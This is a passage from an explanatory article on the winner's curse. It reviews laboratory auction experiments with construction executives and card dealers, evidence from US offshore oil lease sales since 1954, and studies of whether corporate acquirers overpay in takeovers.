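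With four bidders, the executives lost an average of $1.01 per auction, whereas equilibrium bidding would have earned them $5.42. Results varied so much that the average loss alone could have been due to bad luck, but 16 of the 24 winning bids were below the break-even level. The students did about the same, with 63 of 96 winning bids below it. The executives showed little sign of learning during the session.

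When the number of bidders rose from four to seven, the executives' losses grew from $0.57 to $1.98 with an e of $12, and from $2.77 to $3.22 with an e of $24. The executives correctly raised their bids, but not by enough. Dyer and colleagues hesitate to credit them with more insight than the students, because the executives were already losing money and may have raised their bids only to avoid bankruptcy. The researchers reject the idea that the executives weren't trying, since the executives listened carefully, asked relevant questions and could have earned nearly $100 each in three hours.

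Dyer and Kagel then interviewed people in the industry and studied its bidding data to find out why the same executives succeed at work. *Bidding in Common Value Auctions* (1996) gives three reasons, two of which concern bids that are too low. First, contractors can sometimes escape the consequences of such a bid, for example by renegotiating or by recovering money through change orders, which are paid alterations to a job. Second, experienced contractors have learned ways of assessing jobs that help them avoid very low bids in the first place.

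The remaining reason is that contractors' costs differ. After hearing the instructions, one executive asked, "What is my overhead at this time?" The question made no sense in the laboratory, where the job would cost every bidder the same, but it is a good one in the construction business. A firm with idle crews can do a job more cheaply than a busy one. If it wins for that reason, its low bid does not mean its estimate was wrong.

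These explanations are plausible, but they rest partly on the fact that the executives' firms were still in business. A firm can survive even if its jobs turn out worse than it forecast, as long as it can bear the losses. Everyone the researchers interviewed knew of projects that had lost a lot of money. People blamed bad pricing formulas, labor trouble, unreliable subcontractors and the weather, among other things. Selection is not among the causes Dyer and colleagues list, although it would make a firm more likely to win jobs on which it had underestimated such problems.

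*Investigating the Winner's Curse Based on Decision Making in an Auction Environment* describes a later online game, set in the construction market, in which the winner's curse occurred again among 42 participants. Their bidding strategies, strong competition and inaccurate cost estimates all contributed.

Dyer and colleagues expect the winner's curse to be worst in new markets, in markets where participants change often and among occasional bidders. Rules of thumb take time to develop, and they can fail when conditions change. Kagel and Levin compare the executives to chess masters, who remember far more pieces than beginners do when the position comes from a real game, but no more when the pieces are placed randomly.

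### Sports card dealers

Expertise sometimes carries over to the laboratory. In *Naturally Occurring Markets and Exogenous Laboratory Experiments* (2007), Harrison and List recruited dealers and ordinary collectors at a sports card show in Tucson, Arizona. Harrison and List first ran auctions for an imaginary item, using rules much like Kagel and Levin's, except that each person made only one bid that counted.

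With four bidders, the dealers cut their bids by 93 percent of e, while the other participants cut theirs by 40 percent. The break-even cut is 60 percent and the equilibrium cut is about 100 percent, so the dealers were close to equilibrium and the others could expect to lose money. With seven bidders, the dealers cut by 88 percent and the others by 82 percent. The dealers also responded more strongly than the others to the amount of uncertainty, so they were not just bidding low out of habit.

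The dealers did less well in an unfamiliar position. They usually know more than their customers, so Harrison and List put some of them in auctions where one rival knew the item's exact value. The share of dealers who bid above the break-even level rose by 24 percentage points, but the average amount by which their bids exceeded that level did not increase significantly.

In a second experiment, participants bid for a real, unopened pack of 1990 baseball cards, which sold for about $10 in shops. Dealers bid $1.21 less than non-dealers when each group bid separately, a difference that could have been chance, and $2.31 less when one dealer competed against three non-dealers. The lower bids are consistent with dealers avoiding the winner's curse but don't prove it, because nobody knew what the cards inside were worth.

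The dealers succeeded and the builders failed, perhaps because the laboratory task was closer to the dealers' normal work. Selection may also have contributed. Dealers who regularly overpay for cards probably go out of business, so those still at the show may always have been better bidders.

Thaler and the economist Alex Imas recently revisited this research for a book. Writing in Fortune (2025), they describe the winner's curse as one of the first laboratory findings to hold up among experts at high stakes. They also retested most of the book's major findings and, in an article for Chicago Booth, reported that the foundations of behavioral economics were sound. However, the evidence from card dealers suggests that some experts avoid the curse in the roles they know.

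### From individuals to organizations

These experiments weaken a common defense of companies, that intelligent people with money at stake would not keep making such a simple mistake. Participants overbid even though they had no bosses to impress or budgets to protect. A company could therefore lose money at auction through an honest error, even without office politics or deliberately inflated forecasts.

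But the experiments cannot show how often companies make the error or how much it costs them. One analyst who understands selection could build the allowance into a bidding formula, and the company could keep using it after the analyst left. Companies also have far longer to study a decision than a student does, and they usually set large bids in committees, whereas the people in these experiments mostly bid alone.

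Other differences make learning harder for companies. Besides slow feedback and staff turnover, Kagel (2003) points to the high salaries that oil companies pay geologists to estimate reserves. A company that pays so much for estimates may be reluctant to accept how imprecise they are.

Even a correct adjustment can fail if another department undoes it. A geologist at a major oil company told Kagel that after its bidding department started to bid less relative to the geologists' estimates, the company won very few auctions. This left the geologists with little to drill, so they raised their estimates.

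## Offshore oil leases: bids compared with what the tracts produced

Since 1954, the US government has auctioned the rights to drill for oil and gas on thousands of offshore tracts. It announces every bid and records what each tract later produces, so researchers can compare a company's bid with what the tract turned out to be worth. The engineers' warning dates from June 1971, so in principle researchers should also be able to tell whether companies bid differently afterwards.

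### The warning and the company behind it

Ed Capen, Robert Clapp and William Campbell, who worked for the oil company Atlantic Richfield (Arco), published their article in the *Journal of Petroleum Technology*. *On Competitive Bidding* quotes their central claim that a company tends to win the tracts it has overvalued and lose the ones it has undervalued. Thaler quotes a passage in which they wrote that the industry's investments in the Gulf of Mexico since 1950 had paid less than "the local credit union".

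They also pointed to the wide spread of bids. Among serious competitors for the same tract, the highest bid was often 5 to 10 times the lowest. At a 1969 sale on Alaska's North Slope, the winning bids totaled $900 million and the second-highest bids only $370 million. Thaler accepts that such figures don't prove anyone was irrational. They show that companies disagreed about what the tracts were worth, but not whether companies lowered their bids to allow for that disagreement. If two companies value a tract at $100 million and $50 million, the higher bid is double the lower one whether both bid their full estimates or 30 percent of them.

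Large disagreements between estimates call for large corrections. If overestimates and underestimates are equally large in proportion, and the highest estimate for a tract is nine times the lowest, the highest is typically about three times the true value. A company that won with that estimate would tend to lose money if it had bid more than a third of it. The engineers gave similar advice. In a later interview with AAPG Explorer, the magazine of the American Association of Petroleum Geologists, Capen described a strategy of bidding about 30 percent of the estimate, with adjustments for competition and uncertainty.

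In the early 1960s, Atlantic bought almost everything it bid for at a Gulf sale, which strained its budget for a couple of years, and management asked the research department for help. Atlantic therefore learned that it had a problem from how often it won, years before it could know what the tracts contained.

Atlantic's first correction went too far. Campbell cut the bids by about 30 percent, but the geologists had already lowered their estimated chances of success, and the geophysicists had reduced the size of the targets. None of them knew about the others' cuts, and the company bought nothing. Campbell and Clapp then built a simulation of the bidding process, and from 1967 Capen was responsible for applying it to all the company's offshore sales. He says that Arco used the method to set its bids for more than 30 years, until it merged with BP, and that the method saved about $300 million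 at one sale.

If Capen's account is right, Arco understood selection bias and changed what it did. It is less clear whether its results then matched its forecasts. Capen's evidence for the method was that it predicted reasonably well how many leases Arco would buy and how much it would spend. Those predictions are about rivals' bids, so a company could get them right while still overestimating the oil.

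Arco may also have been unusual. Capen recalls that many managers disliked the strategy because they would rather buy leases than maximize profit. Results often took 5 to 10 years to arrive, and by then the people responsible had moved on or been promoted.

### How researchers work out what a tract was worth

The studies of bidding before 1983 cover a fairly simple kind of auction, which *Empirical Implications of Equilibrium Bidding in First-Price, Symmetric, Common Value Auctions* (Hendricks, Pinkse and Porter, 2003) describes. Companies could not drill before a sale. Typically, six of them shared the $12 million cost of a seismic survey, which mapped the rock beneath about 50 tracts. Each company independently interpreted the data, rejected at least half of the tracts and studied the others more closely. It then submitted a separate sealed bid for each tract it wanted. The highest bidder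 paid its bid immediately, had five years to start exploring and owed the government one-sixth of any revenue.

Many tracts were "wildcats", in areas where nobody had drilled. Others, called drainage tracts, were next to a known deposit, so the company that owned the neighboring lease knew more than its rivals.

To value a tract, researchers add up its production over several decades and subtract the royalty and the drilling costs:

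value to the company = 5/6 × revenue − drilling costs

profit = value to the company − winning bid

For example, a tract with revenue of $60 million and drilling costs of $14 million is worth $36 million, so a company that bid $20 million for it makes $16 million. All amounts are discounted to the date of the sale. A tract that nobody drilled counts as worth nothing.

Researchers usually value the oil at its price on the day of the lease sale, so that later price increases don't make careless bids look wise. This is reasonable for early sales, because oil prices adjusted for inflation were nearly constant until 1973, and bidders probably expected them to stay that way. The calculation leaves out the cost of surveys and bid preparation, which came to several hundred thousand dollars per bidder for each tract, so true profits were somewhat lower.

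### Profits on the early leases

Mead, Moseidjord and Sorensen (1983) found that 1,223 Gulf leases sold between 1954 and 1969 lost an average of $192,128 each, with future income discounted at 12.5 percent a year. Only 22 percent of the leases were profitable. *Additional Studies of Competition and Performance in OCS Oil and Gas Sales*, a 1980 report for the US Geological Survey by Mead, Sorensen and colleagues, had put the return on the same leases at 11.3 percent before tax and 9.0 percent after. US manufacturers earned about 11.5 percent after tax, although the two measures are only roughly comparable.

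Hendricks, Porter and Boudreau (1987), in *Information, Returns, and Bidding Behavior in OCS Auctions*, found an average profit on nearly the same leases, partly because they used a lower discount rate, 5 percent above inflation. The average profit therefore depends on what the companies could have earned elsewhere, and it is weak evidence about selection bias.

The pattern across tracts is more informative. Mead and colleagues' 1980 figures show lower returns where more companies bid:

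| Bidders for the lease | Number of leases | Return after tax |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 411 | 11.1% |
| 2 | 245 | 10.5% |
| 3 or 4 | 254 | 10.0% |
| 5 or more | 313 | 7.8% |

Hendricks, Porter and Boudreau found that, in new areas, winners lost money on average when seven or more companies bid. They thought it equally plausible that companies had underestimated the selection effect and that companies had not known how many rivals they would face. Suppose a company expects four rivals on every tract but meets two on some and seven on others. Its allowance for the selection effect will be too large where it meets two and too small where it meets seven, even if it is right on average.

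The earlier finding that 12 of 18 frequent bidders would have earned more by bidding less comes from the same study. Thaler adds that the median company would have earned the most by bidding 68 percent of what it did, and Texaco by bidding only 15 percent. These figures are calculated in hindsight, so a company that was just unlucky also appears to have overbid. If each company were equally likely to appear to have bid too much or too little, at least 12 of the 18 would appear to have overbid about one time in eight. Luck is a less convincing explanation for a figure as extreme as Texaco's.

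Drainage tracts provide some evidence that companies understood selection. A company that outbids a better-informed neighbor has good reason to worry that it bid too much, and novices in a similar position lost a lot of money in laboratory experiments. Oil companies in this position broke even on average, while the neighbors made large profits. The less-informed companies evidently bid low enough to protect themselves.

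Some companies may have learned this from experience. In *Competition in Outer Shelf Oil and Gas Lease Auctions*, Mead and the same co-authors (1986) found that companies with a larger share of past leases paid less for new ones of similar quality. Depending on the model, a company that had won 10 percent of earlier leases paid about 18 to 32 percent less than a newcomer. The researchers attribute the difference to disappointing returns on the leases of the 1950s. If they are right, companies were correcting their bids well before anyone published a warning. But experienced companies also knew the geology better. And in 1980, Mead and colleagues had found no steady rise in returns on wildcat leases within the same geological areas.

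### Bidding before the warning

Hendricks, Pinkse and Porter ran the most careful test, using 1,260 wildcat tracts off Texas and Louisiana. Their sample ends in December 1970, six months before the engineers' article appeared, so it shows how companies bid before the published warning, though Arco was already using its method for the last few sales.

The researchers focused on the 12 companies and consortia that bid most often and made about 80 percent of all bids. Since bidders don't know exactly how many rivals they will face, the researchers counted how many of the 12 had bid in the area surrounding each tract. They classed 501 tracts with one to six such bidders as less contested and 752 with seven or more as more contested.

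Hendricks and colleagues measured the selection effect, which they call the "winner's curse", by comparing tracts that received similar bids. For bids of about $1 million, the tracts that those bids won were worth less, on average, than all the tracts that received such bids. The difference was about $2 million in less contested areas and about $5 million in more contested ones. If winning revealed nothing about a tract's value, the two averages would be the same.

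The table gives averages in millions of 1982 dollars.

| | Less contested tracts | More contested tracts |
|---|---|---|
| Winning bid | 2.76 | 8.51 |
| Value to the company | 8.00 | 12.12 |
| Selection effect | 2.73 | 6.13 |

The estimates of the selection effect are imprecise, with standard errors of $1.18 million and $1.61 million, but the effect was clearly large. On less contested tracts, it was about as large as the winning bid.

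As a group, the 12 bidders nevertheless bid low enough to allow for selection bias. At every level of bidding, they bid less than the average value of both the tracts they bid for and the tracts they won. On more contested tracts, they bid only about a third of what the tracts they won were worth. Profits per tract were similar on more and less contested tracts, whereas companies that ignored selection should have earned much less where they had more rivals.

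Texaco failed both tests. At every bid level, the tracts it bid on were worth less on average than it bid, even counting the ones it lost. Selection alone can't explain this, because it affects only the tracts a company wins. Texaco seems to have been too optimistic about tracts in general, which fits overconfidence better than a failure to think about rivals.

Avoiding losses is an easy standard, so Hendricks and colleagues also tested whether the companies' bids were the most profitable ones available. Suppose a company bids $5 million and has a 40 percent chance of winning, and another $100,000 would raise that chance by one percentage point. The increase would cost $40,000 on average, since the company pays it only if it wins. It is worthwhile only if one percent of the profit from winning exceeds $40,000, which requires a profit of more than $4 million. A company that stops at $5 million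 is therefore bidding as if the tract were worth $9 million:

implied value = bid + (chance of winning / increase in that chance per extra dollar)

A slightly higher bid changes who wins only when the best rival bid is almost the same. The researchers therefore compared the implied values with the actual values of tracts where a company and its strongest rival bid about the same amount.

On more contested tracts, the values implied by the bids matched what the tracts produced at most levels of bidding, except the very lowest and highest. On less contested tracts, the implied values were too high for bids above roughly $1 million, so companies seem to have overestimated what those tracts contained. The researchers also tested a model in which companies ignore what winning reveals, and rejected it for both groups of tracts.

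This is the reverse of the laboratory results, in which bidders did reasonably well against a few rivals and badly against many. It also casts doubt on the idea that oil companies adjusted only partly, since partial adjustment does the most damage in crowded auctions. However, bidders may see differences between tracts that researchers can't. Hendricks and colleagues warn that this can make the implied and actual values differ even when everyone bids optimally, so the apparent mistake on less contested tracts may be partly an artifact.

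The results also favor the explanation in which companies were less at fault for the losses on tracts with seven or more bidders. The losses appear when researchers group tracts by how many companies actually bid, but disappear when they group them by how much competition a company could have expected.

### Is a tract worth the same to every company?

All of this assumes that a tract is worth about the same to every bidder. If companies have different costs, one may win because it can drill more cheaply, so a high bid does not necessarily reflect an overestimate. Some economists have analyzed the lease sales on the assumption that costs differ.

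Hendricks and colleagues reply that the cost differences are too small. An exploratory well cost roughly $1 million and a seismic study less, while the average winning bid was over $6 million and the second-highest about $3 million. They also calculated that if each company had known exactly what a tract was worth to it, the bids would imply that winners made around $20 million per tract. Preparing a bid cost only a few hundred thousand dollars, so profits that large should have attracted many more bidders.

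Compiani, Haile and Sant'Anna (2018), in *Common Values, Unobserved Heterogeneity, and Endogenous Entry in U.S. Offshore Oil Lease Auction*, studied this question without production records. In a common-value auction, a bidder should value a tract less when it faces more rivals. This is hard to detect because promising tracts attract both more bidders and higher bids. They therefore used the number of companies that owned neighboring leases. These neighbors can investigate the tract more cheaply, so tracts with more of them tend to attract more bidders for reasons unrelated to the tract's quality.

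They found a common value only after allowing for qualities of a tract that bidders could see and researchers could not. The result supports Hendricks and colleagues' view that there was a selection effect to correct for. It is weaker evidence that companies did correct for it, because the method assumes that they bid optimally.

### Bids and profits after 1971

Bids rose, though they should have fallen if companies had learned from the warning to bid more cautiously. Mead and colleagues reported in 1980 that the average winning bid was $2.2 million in the sales of 1954–69 and $10.9 million in those of 1970–75. A model they had fitted to the earlier sales greatly underpredicted the later bids. Bids rose for large and small companies, for joint and solo bidders, and for wildcat and drainage tracts.

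Oil prices jumped after 1973 and more companies took part in each auction, so bids might have risen even further without the warning. Each additional bidder raised the winning bid by less than before, which is consistent with companies having learned to make a larger allowance for rivals. Mead and colleagues don't claim this as evidence of learning, and many other things had also changed.

Profits can't settle the question for these years. Once prices started to move, researchers no longer knew what price bidders expected, so they can't tell whether a bidder overestimated the oil in a tract or the price it would bring. Hendricks, Pinkse and Porter end their sample in 1970 for this reason. The bidding environment changed just two years after the warning, before many companies could have acted on it and seen the results.

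*Recent U.S. Offshore Oil and Gas Lease Bidding* (Haile, Hendricks and Porter, 2010) follows the Gulf sales over a longer period. In the table, bids and profits are averages per tract in millions of 1982 dollars. The last column gives the average gap between the two highest bids, as a share of the highest.

| Years of sale | Winning bid | Profit | Gap between top two bids |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1954–72 | 9.54 | 1.60 | 44% (1954–79) |
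| 1980–82 | 16.93 | −12.32 | 44% |
| 1983–87 | 2.73 | 6.25 | 40% |
| 1988–92 | 0.53 | 0.54 | 46% |
| 1993–97 | 0.48 | −0.37 | 45% |

The last profit figure is probably too low, because many of those leases were still producing when the data ended.

A decade after the warning, companies lost an average of $12.32 million per tract on the 578 tracts sold in 1980–82, or about $7 billion in total. These losses may reflect expectations about oil prices rather than a failure to learn. Oil had just become far more expensive, and companies expected its price to keep rising. The calculation values the oil at the price on the day of the sale, so a company that paid for an expected increase appears to have overpaid. With the same production and costs, revenue would have had to be about 55 percent higher for the average tract to break even, which a company could easily have expected after the price increases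 of the 1970s.

Prices fell instead, so the actual losses were larger than the table shows. Still, a mistaken price forecast that all companies share is not selection bias. The losses would be better evidence of selection bias if they were concentrated on the tracts where the most competition was expected, but Haile and colleagues don't break them down that way.

### Why bids collapsed in 1983

Bids fell sharply from 1983 onward. The average winning bid was $15.07 million in 1954–82 and $0.97 million in 1983–2006, and the average number of bids per tract fell from 3.2 to 1.3. The government changed how it sold leases in 1983, which could explain the drop, although some companies may also have become more careful after the losses of 1980–82.

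Until then, companies had nominated the tracts that interested them, and the government had chosen a limited number to sell. Under the new system, called area-wide leasing, it offered almost every available tract at every sale. It had offered fewer than 8,000 tracts in the first 29 years, and it offered more than 71,000 in the next five. Companies no longer had to compete for the same few tracts, and by 1988–92 three-quarters of the tracts that received bids received only one. Companies also lost the information that nominations had given them. A nomination had suggested that at least one other company thought a tract was promising, and Haile and colleagues think knowing this may have made the winner's curse less severe.

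The way bids fell also suggests that companies were not simply correcting for selection. A company that had learned to make this correction would cut its bids more where it expected more rivals. The table compares Haile and colleagues' figures for average winning bids, in millions of 1982 dollars.

| Number of bidders | 1954–79 | 1988–92 | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.85 | 0.28 | 90% |
| 2 | 5.92 | 0.62 | 90% |
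| 3–4 | 10.49 | 1.01 | 90% |
| 5–9 | 23.97 | 2.01 | 92% |
| 10–18 | 48.33 | 4.99 | 90% |

The fall was almost the same whether one company bid or ten. The comparison is rough, because bidders didn't know in advance how many companies would bid, and the tracts themselves had changed. But something that made all tracts cheaper seems a likelier cause than a new understanding of selection bias.

Lower oil prices explain part of the fall in winning bids. The average price of crude was 18 percent lower in 1983–87 than in 1980–82, and expectations of future prices probably fell further. But winning bids fell by 84 percent, even though the tracts sold in 1983–87 proved more valuable on average than those sold in 1980–82.

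Better technology came too late to explain the start of the collapse. Three-dimensional seismic surveys give a much clearer picture of underground rock, but fewer than 5 percent of the wells drilled in the Gulf in 1989 used them, rising to 80 percent by 1996. More accurate estimates should have brought bids closer together, but the gap between the two highest bids didn't narrow, and it was 48 percent in 1998–2002.

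The gap could have stayed steady even if companies had learned to correct their bids, because the percentage gap doesn't change when every company bids the same fraction of its estimate. Shrinking the estimates toward the average for comparable tracts would narrow it. For example, two companies might value a tract at $100 million and $56 million when comparable tracts average $40 million. If each gives equal weight to its own estimate and the average, the estimates become $70 million and $48 million, and the gap falls from 44 to 31 percent. The record therefore gives no sign that companies began to shrink their estimates in this way, but it can't rule out simpler corrections. The companies also continued to disagree about what tracts were worth, so they still had a selection effect to correct for.

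The profits after 1983 are also hard to interpret. From 1980 to 2002, companies made an average of $3.76 million per tract in deep water and lost an average of $1.64 million per tract in shallow water. The deep-water profits came largely from tracts next to leases that the winner already owned, so they may reflect better information and weak competition more than careful bidding.

Haile and colleagues also looked at tracts where a company with a neighboring lease had bid and lost, because the winner's curse should be worst there. In shallow water, companies without a neighboring lease that won such tracts in 1988–92 lost an average of $2.63 million, more than other winners did. In deep water, they made an average of $33.88 million. There were only 69 shallow tracts and 22 deep ones, and a few large discoveries can dominate an average over 22 tracts.

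### Did the warning help companies collude?

Arco's lawyers and some of its managers were reluctant to let the engineers publish the company's strategy. Capen recalls that the vice president for research saw that publishing it could lower everyone's bids, and called this "legalized collusion".

A company that overbids by mistake and loses money on the average tract it wins gains by bidding less, whatever its rivals do. In a cartel, however, each member is tempted to bid slightly more than agreed, because it can then win a tract cheaply from the others. Companies can correct a mistake after reading about it in a published article, but the article can't stop cartel members from outbidding each other.

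A cartel would also have been difficult to run. More than 130 companies took part in the first 20 years of lease sales, and Mead and his co-authors pointed out in 1986 that companies in a cartel can't stop an outsider from bidding more in a sealed-bid auction. They knew of no allegation of bid-rigging since the sales began in 1954. The strongest evidence against the suspicion is that bids rose after 1971. If the engineers hoped to lower bids across the industry, they did not succeed in the next few years.

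Collusion among a few neighbors is more plausible. Before 1983, when several companies owned leases next to a drainage tract, their bids were consistent with acting as one. Area-wide leasing made this more common, and by 1993–97, 91 percent of the tracts sold were next to one that the government had already sold. Owners who know roughly the same things about a deposit have a strong reason not to compete for it. Haile and colleagues proposed several ways to test for this but had not yet reached a conclusion. Neighbors who collude this way are using their shared knowledge of the area, so they would not need a warning about the winner's curse.

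### Joint bidding

Companies could also reduce the selection effect by bidding together. In the earlier example, ten companies bid their estimates, with noise of 20, for a tract worth 100, and the winner overpays by an average of 31. If they form five pairs and each pair bids the average of its two estimates, the noise falls to 14 and the average overpayment falls to 16. Slightly more than half of the improvement comes from having fewer bidders, and the rest comes from better estimates.

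Regulators may worry about the smaller number of bidders because it can lower the price even when nobody makes a mistake. Hendricks and Porter, who studied joint bids for Gulf leases from 1954 to 1979, suggest that the government may have allowed them because many companies couldn't afford to buy leases alone. In late 1975, the government barred the eight largest oil producers from bidding with one another.

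The evidence mildly favors joint bidding. Joint bidders earned 10.1 percent after tax on the leases of 1954–69, compared with 8.4 percent for solo bidders, according to Mead and colleagues' 1980 report. Part of the difference came from joint bidders buying more of the profitable drainage tracts. In 1986, Mead and colleagues found that joint bidders paid about the same as solo bidders for similar leases, which suggests that they did not profit mainly by suppressing prices. They may have been better at choosing tracts.

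Partners in joint bids did not always share everything they knew. Haile and colleagues report that companies usually agreed to bid together shortly before a sale, after each had done its own research. They suspect that companies were reluctant to reveal how they interpreted seismic data. Joint bidding also spreads risk, so a company could benefit from it without understanding selection bias.

### Recent sales

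Some people in the industry believe little has changed. AAPG Explorer's *Bid Winners Can Face 'Curse'* says the curse persists even though everyone knows about it, but its main present-day evidence is the fall in acquirers' share prices after takeovers. In *Winner's curse*, Walls examined deep-water sales in the central Gulf from 2000 to 2018 and concluded that significant overbidding was still pervasive. From 2010 on, the winning bid on tracts with at least two bidders was on average slightly more than double the next bid. In 2012, Statoil paid $126 million more for one tract than it needed to.

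Walls defines an overbid as the difference between the winning bid and the next one, or the government's minimum if there is no other bid. By this measure, almost every winner overbids, even one whose tract later proves very profitable. A winning bid that is double the next leaves a gap of 50 percent of the winning bid, close to the 44 percent gap from the 1950s through the 1970s. Walls shows that companies still disagree widely about what tracts are worth, but he doesn't compare bids with production, so he can't show that the winners paid too much.

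His advice is more revealing about what the industry has learned. He recommends that a company estimate the value of a tract and choose the bid that maximizes this quantity:

chance of winning × (estimated value − bid)

In his example, a company that values a tract at $30 million should bid $4.2 million. The formula does not account for a company being more likely to win when its estimate is too high. It is essentially the model that Hendricks and colleagues tested on the sales of 1954–70 and rejected because companies were already bidding more carefully than it predicted. The recommended bid is low only because competition is weak, and it would be higher if there were more rivals.

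## Corporate acquirers as a group: four decades of deal results

Takeovers are harder to evaluate than oil tracts, where researchers can count the barrels produced. An acquirer usually merges the company it buys into its own business, and outsiders can then no longer see what the purchase earns. Most research on takeovers has therefore relied on the acquirer's share price. By that measure, the average acquirer did about as well in the 2010s as in the 1980s, when economists first suggested that acquirers suffer from the winner's curse. Acquirers may have learned nothing, but there are other possible explanations, and recent research gives good reasons to distrust share price as a measure.

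### The charge and the usual test

An acquirer normally has to offer a premium over the target's pre-bid market price. The premium is worth paying only if the two companies gain at least that much by combining, for example by closing duplicate offices. Economists call such gains synergies.

Varaiya and Ferris (1987), in *Overpaying in Corporate Takeovers*, studied 96 acquisitions from 1974 to 1983. On average, the winning premium was larger than the gain that the stock market expected from the takeover. The winners' shares also did significantly worse than expected from 20 days before the announcement to 100 days after it. The winner's curse would produce these results, but so would hubris as Roll describes it, which can lead a bidder to overpay even without rivals.

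Later studies mostly use the announcement return, which covers only a few days. Researchers first use several months of earlier prices to estimate how the acquirer's shares normally move with the market:

expected return = a + b × market return

They then subtract the expected return from the actual return on each day around the announcement and add up the differences. Suppose an acquirer is worth $10 billion, a is zero and b is 1.2. Over the three days around the announcement, the market rises by 1 percent and the acquirer's shares fall by 1 percent. The expected return is 1.2 percent, so the announcement return is −2.2 percent, a loss of $220 million.

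If investors judge the deal correctly and learn nothing else from the announcement, the acquirer has overpaid by $220 million. An acquirer can avoid such a loss and still get less from the deal than it forecast, which is the milder form of the winner's curse that Thaler describes. Researchers would need the acquirer's forecasts to detect this, and companies seldom publish them.

### Two merger waves

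Moeller, Schlingemann and Stulz (2005), in *Wealth Destruction on a Massive Scale?*, calculated that acquirers' shareholders lost $7 billion around deal announcements in the 1980s and $240 billion from 1998 through 2001. The loss per dollar spent on acquisitions rose from 1.6 cents to 12 cents, which implies that acquirers spent between four and five times as much in the later period. NBER's *Big Firms Lose Value in Acquisitions*, which summarizes research by the same economists, puts the loss on purchases of listed companies at 5.9 cents per dollar over 20 years, but the average purchase of a private company benefited the acquirer's shareholders.

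A few deals by companies with extremely high share prices account for the losses of 1998–2001. Without them, acquirers' shareholders would have gained. In those deals, the combined value of the acquirer and the target fell. Overpayment alone can't explain that, because it only transfers money to the target's shareholders. Investors must have expected the mergers to damage the businesses or lowered their opinion of the acquirers themselves. *Bidder-Specific Synergies and the Evolution of Acquirer Returns* (Dessaint, Eckbo and Golubov, 2023) reports that Moeller and her co-authors favored the second explanation. If that explanation is right, much of the $240 billion was a correction of inflated share prices and has little to do with selection bias.

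The next merger wave, from 2003 to 2007, gave acquirers a chance to show they had learned from these losses. In *How Have M&As Changed?* (2011), Alexandridis, Mavrovitis and Travlos compared it with the wave of 1993–99, using 3,206 purchases of listed companies. Acquirers seemed more careful in the later wave. The average premium fell from 45.0 percent to 37.9 percent, and the share of deals by companies that made several acquisitions within two years fell from 43 percent to 28 percent. Fewer chief executives held on to stock options they could have exercised at a large profit. Researchers treat holding such options as a sign of overconfidence because it suggests the executive expects the shares to keep rising.

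Announcement returns to the acquirers' shareholders averaged −1.5 percent from 1993 to 2007 and did not improve in the second wave. For deals paid in cash, they got worse. Returns over the three years after each deal did not improve either.

On a target worth $1 billion, the lower premium saved an acquirer $71 million. Its shareholders should have gained that money unless the deals had become less valuable, and in cash deals the combined gain of acquirer and target did shrink. Alexandridis and his co-authors suggest that acquirers with plenty of cash spent it on worse deals. They also point out that investors tend to react more favorably to takeovers when markets are booming, as they were in the late 1990s, which would mean the comparison understates any improvement in the deals.

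The lower premiums are weak evidence of a correction for selection bias. Acquirers bought a smaller share of the market in 2003–07, so they may have paid less because they faced less competition. If they were correcting for selection bias, premiums should have fallen most for the targets that are hardest to value. Premiums fell most for high-tech companies, which fits, but also for manufacturers, which are not obviously hard to value.

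### The reported turn after 2009

Alexandridis, Antypas and Travlos (2017), in *Value Creation from M&As*, reported that acquirers had finally begun to profit from buying listed companies. Their data cover 26,078 US deals from 1990 to 2015.

| | 1990–2009 | 2010–15 |
|---|---|---|
| Listed targets: average announcement return | −1.08% | 1.05% |
| Listed targets: share of deals with a positive return | 42% | 54% |
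| Listed targets: acquirer's average gain | −$178 million | $30 million |
| Deals of $500 million or more: average announcement return | −0.36% | 2.54% |
| Deals of $500 million or more: acquirer's average gain | −$263 million | $62 million |

Returns from buying private companies, which were already positive, barely changed on average.

Premiums did not fall this time. The gain that investors expected for acquirer and target together more than tripled, to 4.5 percent of their combined value, so acquirers got more for a similar premium. They may have become more selective, or had better opportunities while borrowing was unusually cheap. The results don't show whether they had begun to discount their estimates. Lower overconfidence doesn't fully explain the improvement either, because overconfidence had already fallen by the stock-option measure in 2003–07, when returns did not improve.

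Alexandridis and colleagues attribute the improvement to better corporate governance. After the 2008 financial crisis, new rules and pressure from shareholders made directors more accountable, and the share of independent directors on acquirers' boards rose from about 65 to 80 percent. In their main test, they estimate how much governance differed after 2009, then check whether the governance predicted from that estimate explains announcement returns. This in effect uses the date as a stand-in for governance, so they would also attribute to governance the effects of anything else that improved after 2009. They acknowledge the problem and advise caution.

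A smaller comparison avoids some of this difficulty by looking at 172 acquirers that made large deals both before and after the turn. Announcement returns rose by an average of 3.0 percentage points for the fifth of companies whose boards gained the most independence, and fell by 2.0 points for the fifth that gained the least. Each group contains only about 34 companies, and a company that makes its board more independent may be changing other things too.

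### A flat average that hides a rise

Dessaint, Eckbo and Golubov studied a longer period, examining 23,553 deals that 5,356 US companies announced between 1981 and 2017. They left out companies that made only one deal. The average seven-day announcement return was 0.97 percent and showed no lasting trend. It rose after the financial crisis, but most of that rise had disappeared by the end of 2017. This makes a lasting improvement across the whole takeover market unlikely, but it doesn't quite refute the earlier study, which found the improvement mainly in large deals and purchases of listed companies. Only 23 percent of the targets in the longer study were listed.

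The flat average hides a change in which companies were making acquisitions. In this invented example, each company's announcement return improves by two percentage points in a decade:

| | 1985 | 1995 | 2005 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company A | 2% | 4% | No deals |
| Company B | No deals | 0% | 2% |
| Average | 2% | 2% | 2% |

The average stays the same because company B starts from a lower level than company A. Dessaint and colleagues found the same pattern. When they compared each company's deals only with that company's other deals, announcement returns were 5.4 percentage points higher in 2017 than in the 1980s. To test whether chance could explain the increase, they randomly swapped the acquirers' identities within each year and repeated the analysis 1,000 times. Returns rose by 0.17 points a year in the real data and never by more than 0.09 in the shuffled data.

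The same companies improved over time, which is consistent with learning, but they don't seem to have learned through practice on their own deals. Neither the number of deals a company had made nor its age explained the rise, and the trend became stronger when the researchers kept only each company's first two deals.

Companies might also learn from other companies' mistakes or from published research. That would fit this pattern, because it would raise returns for all companies in the same years, whatever their own experience. But any other change that affected the whole market would fit it too, and the study has no direct evidence that companies learned this way.

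Dessaint and colleagues also found no evidence that the rise came from changes in governance at individual companies, including more independent boards, more pay in shares and more ownership by large investors. Growing industry concentration did not explain it either, and a shift toward better financial advisers explained at most a small part.

The size of the rise also calls for caution. Half of the acquirers made all their deals within 53 months, so few companies can be compared across decades. The five-point figure comes from linking many short, overlapping comparisons, as in the example above. At 0.17 points a year, the increase over 53 months is about three-quarters of a point.

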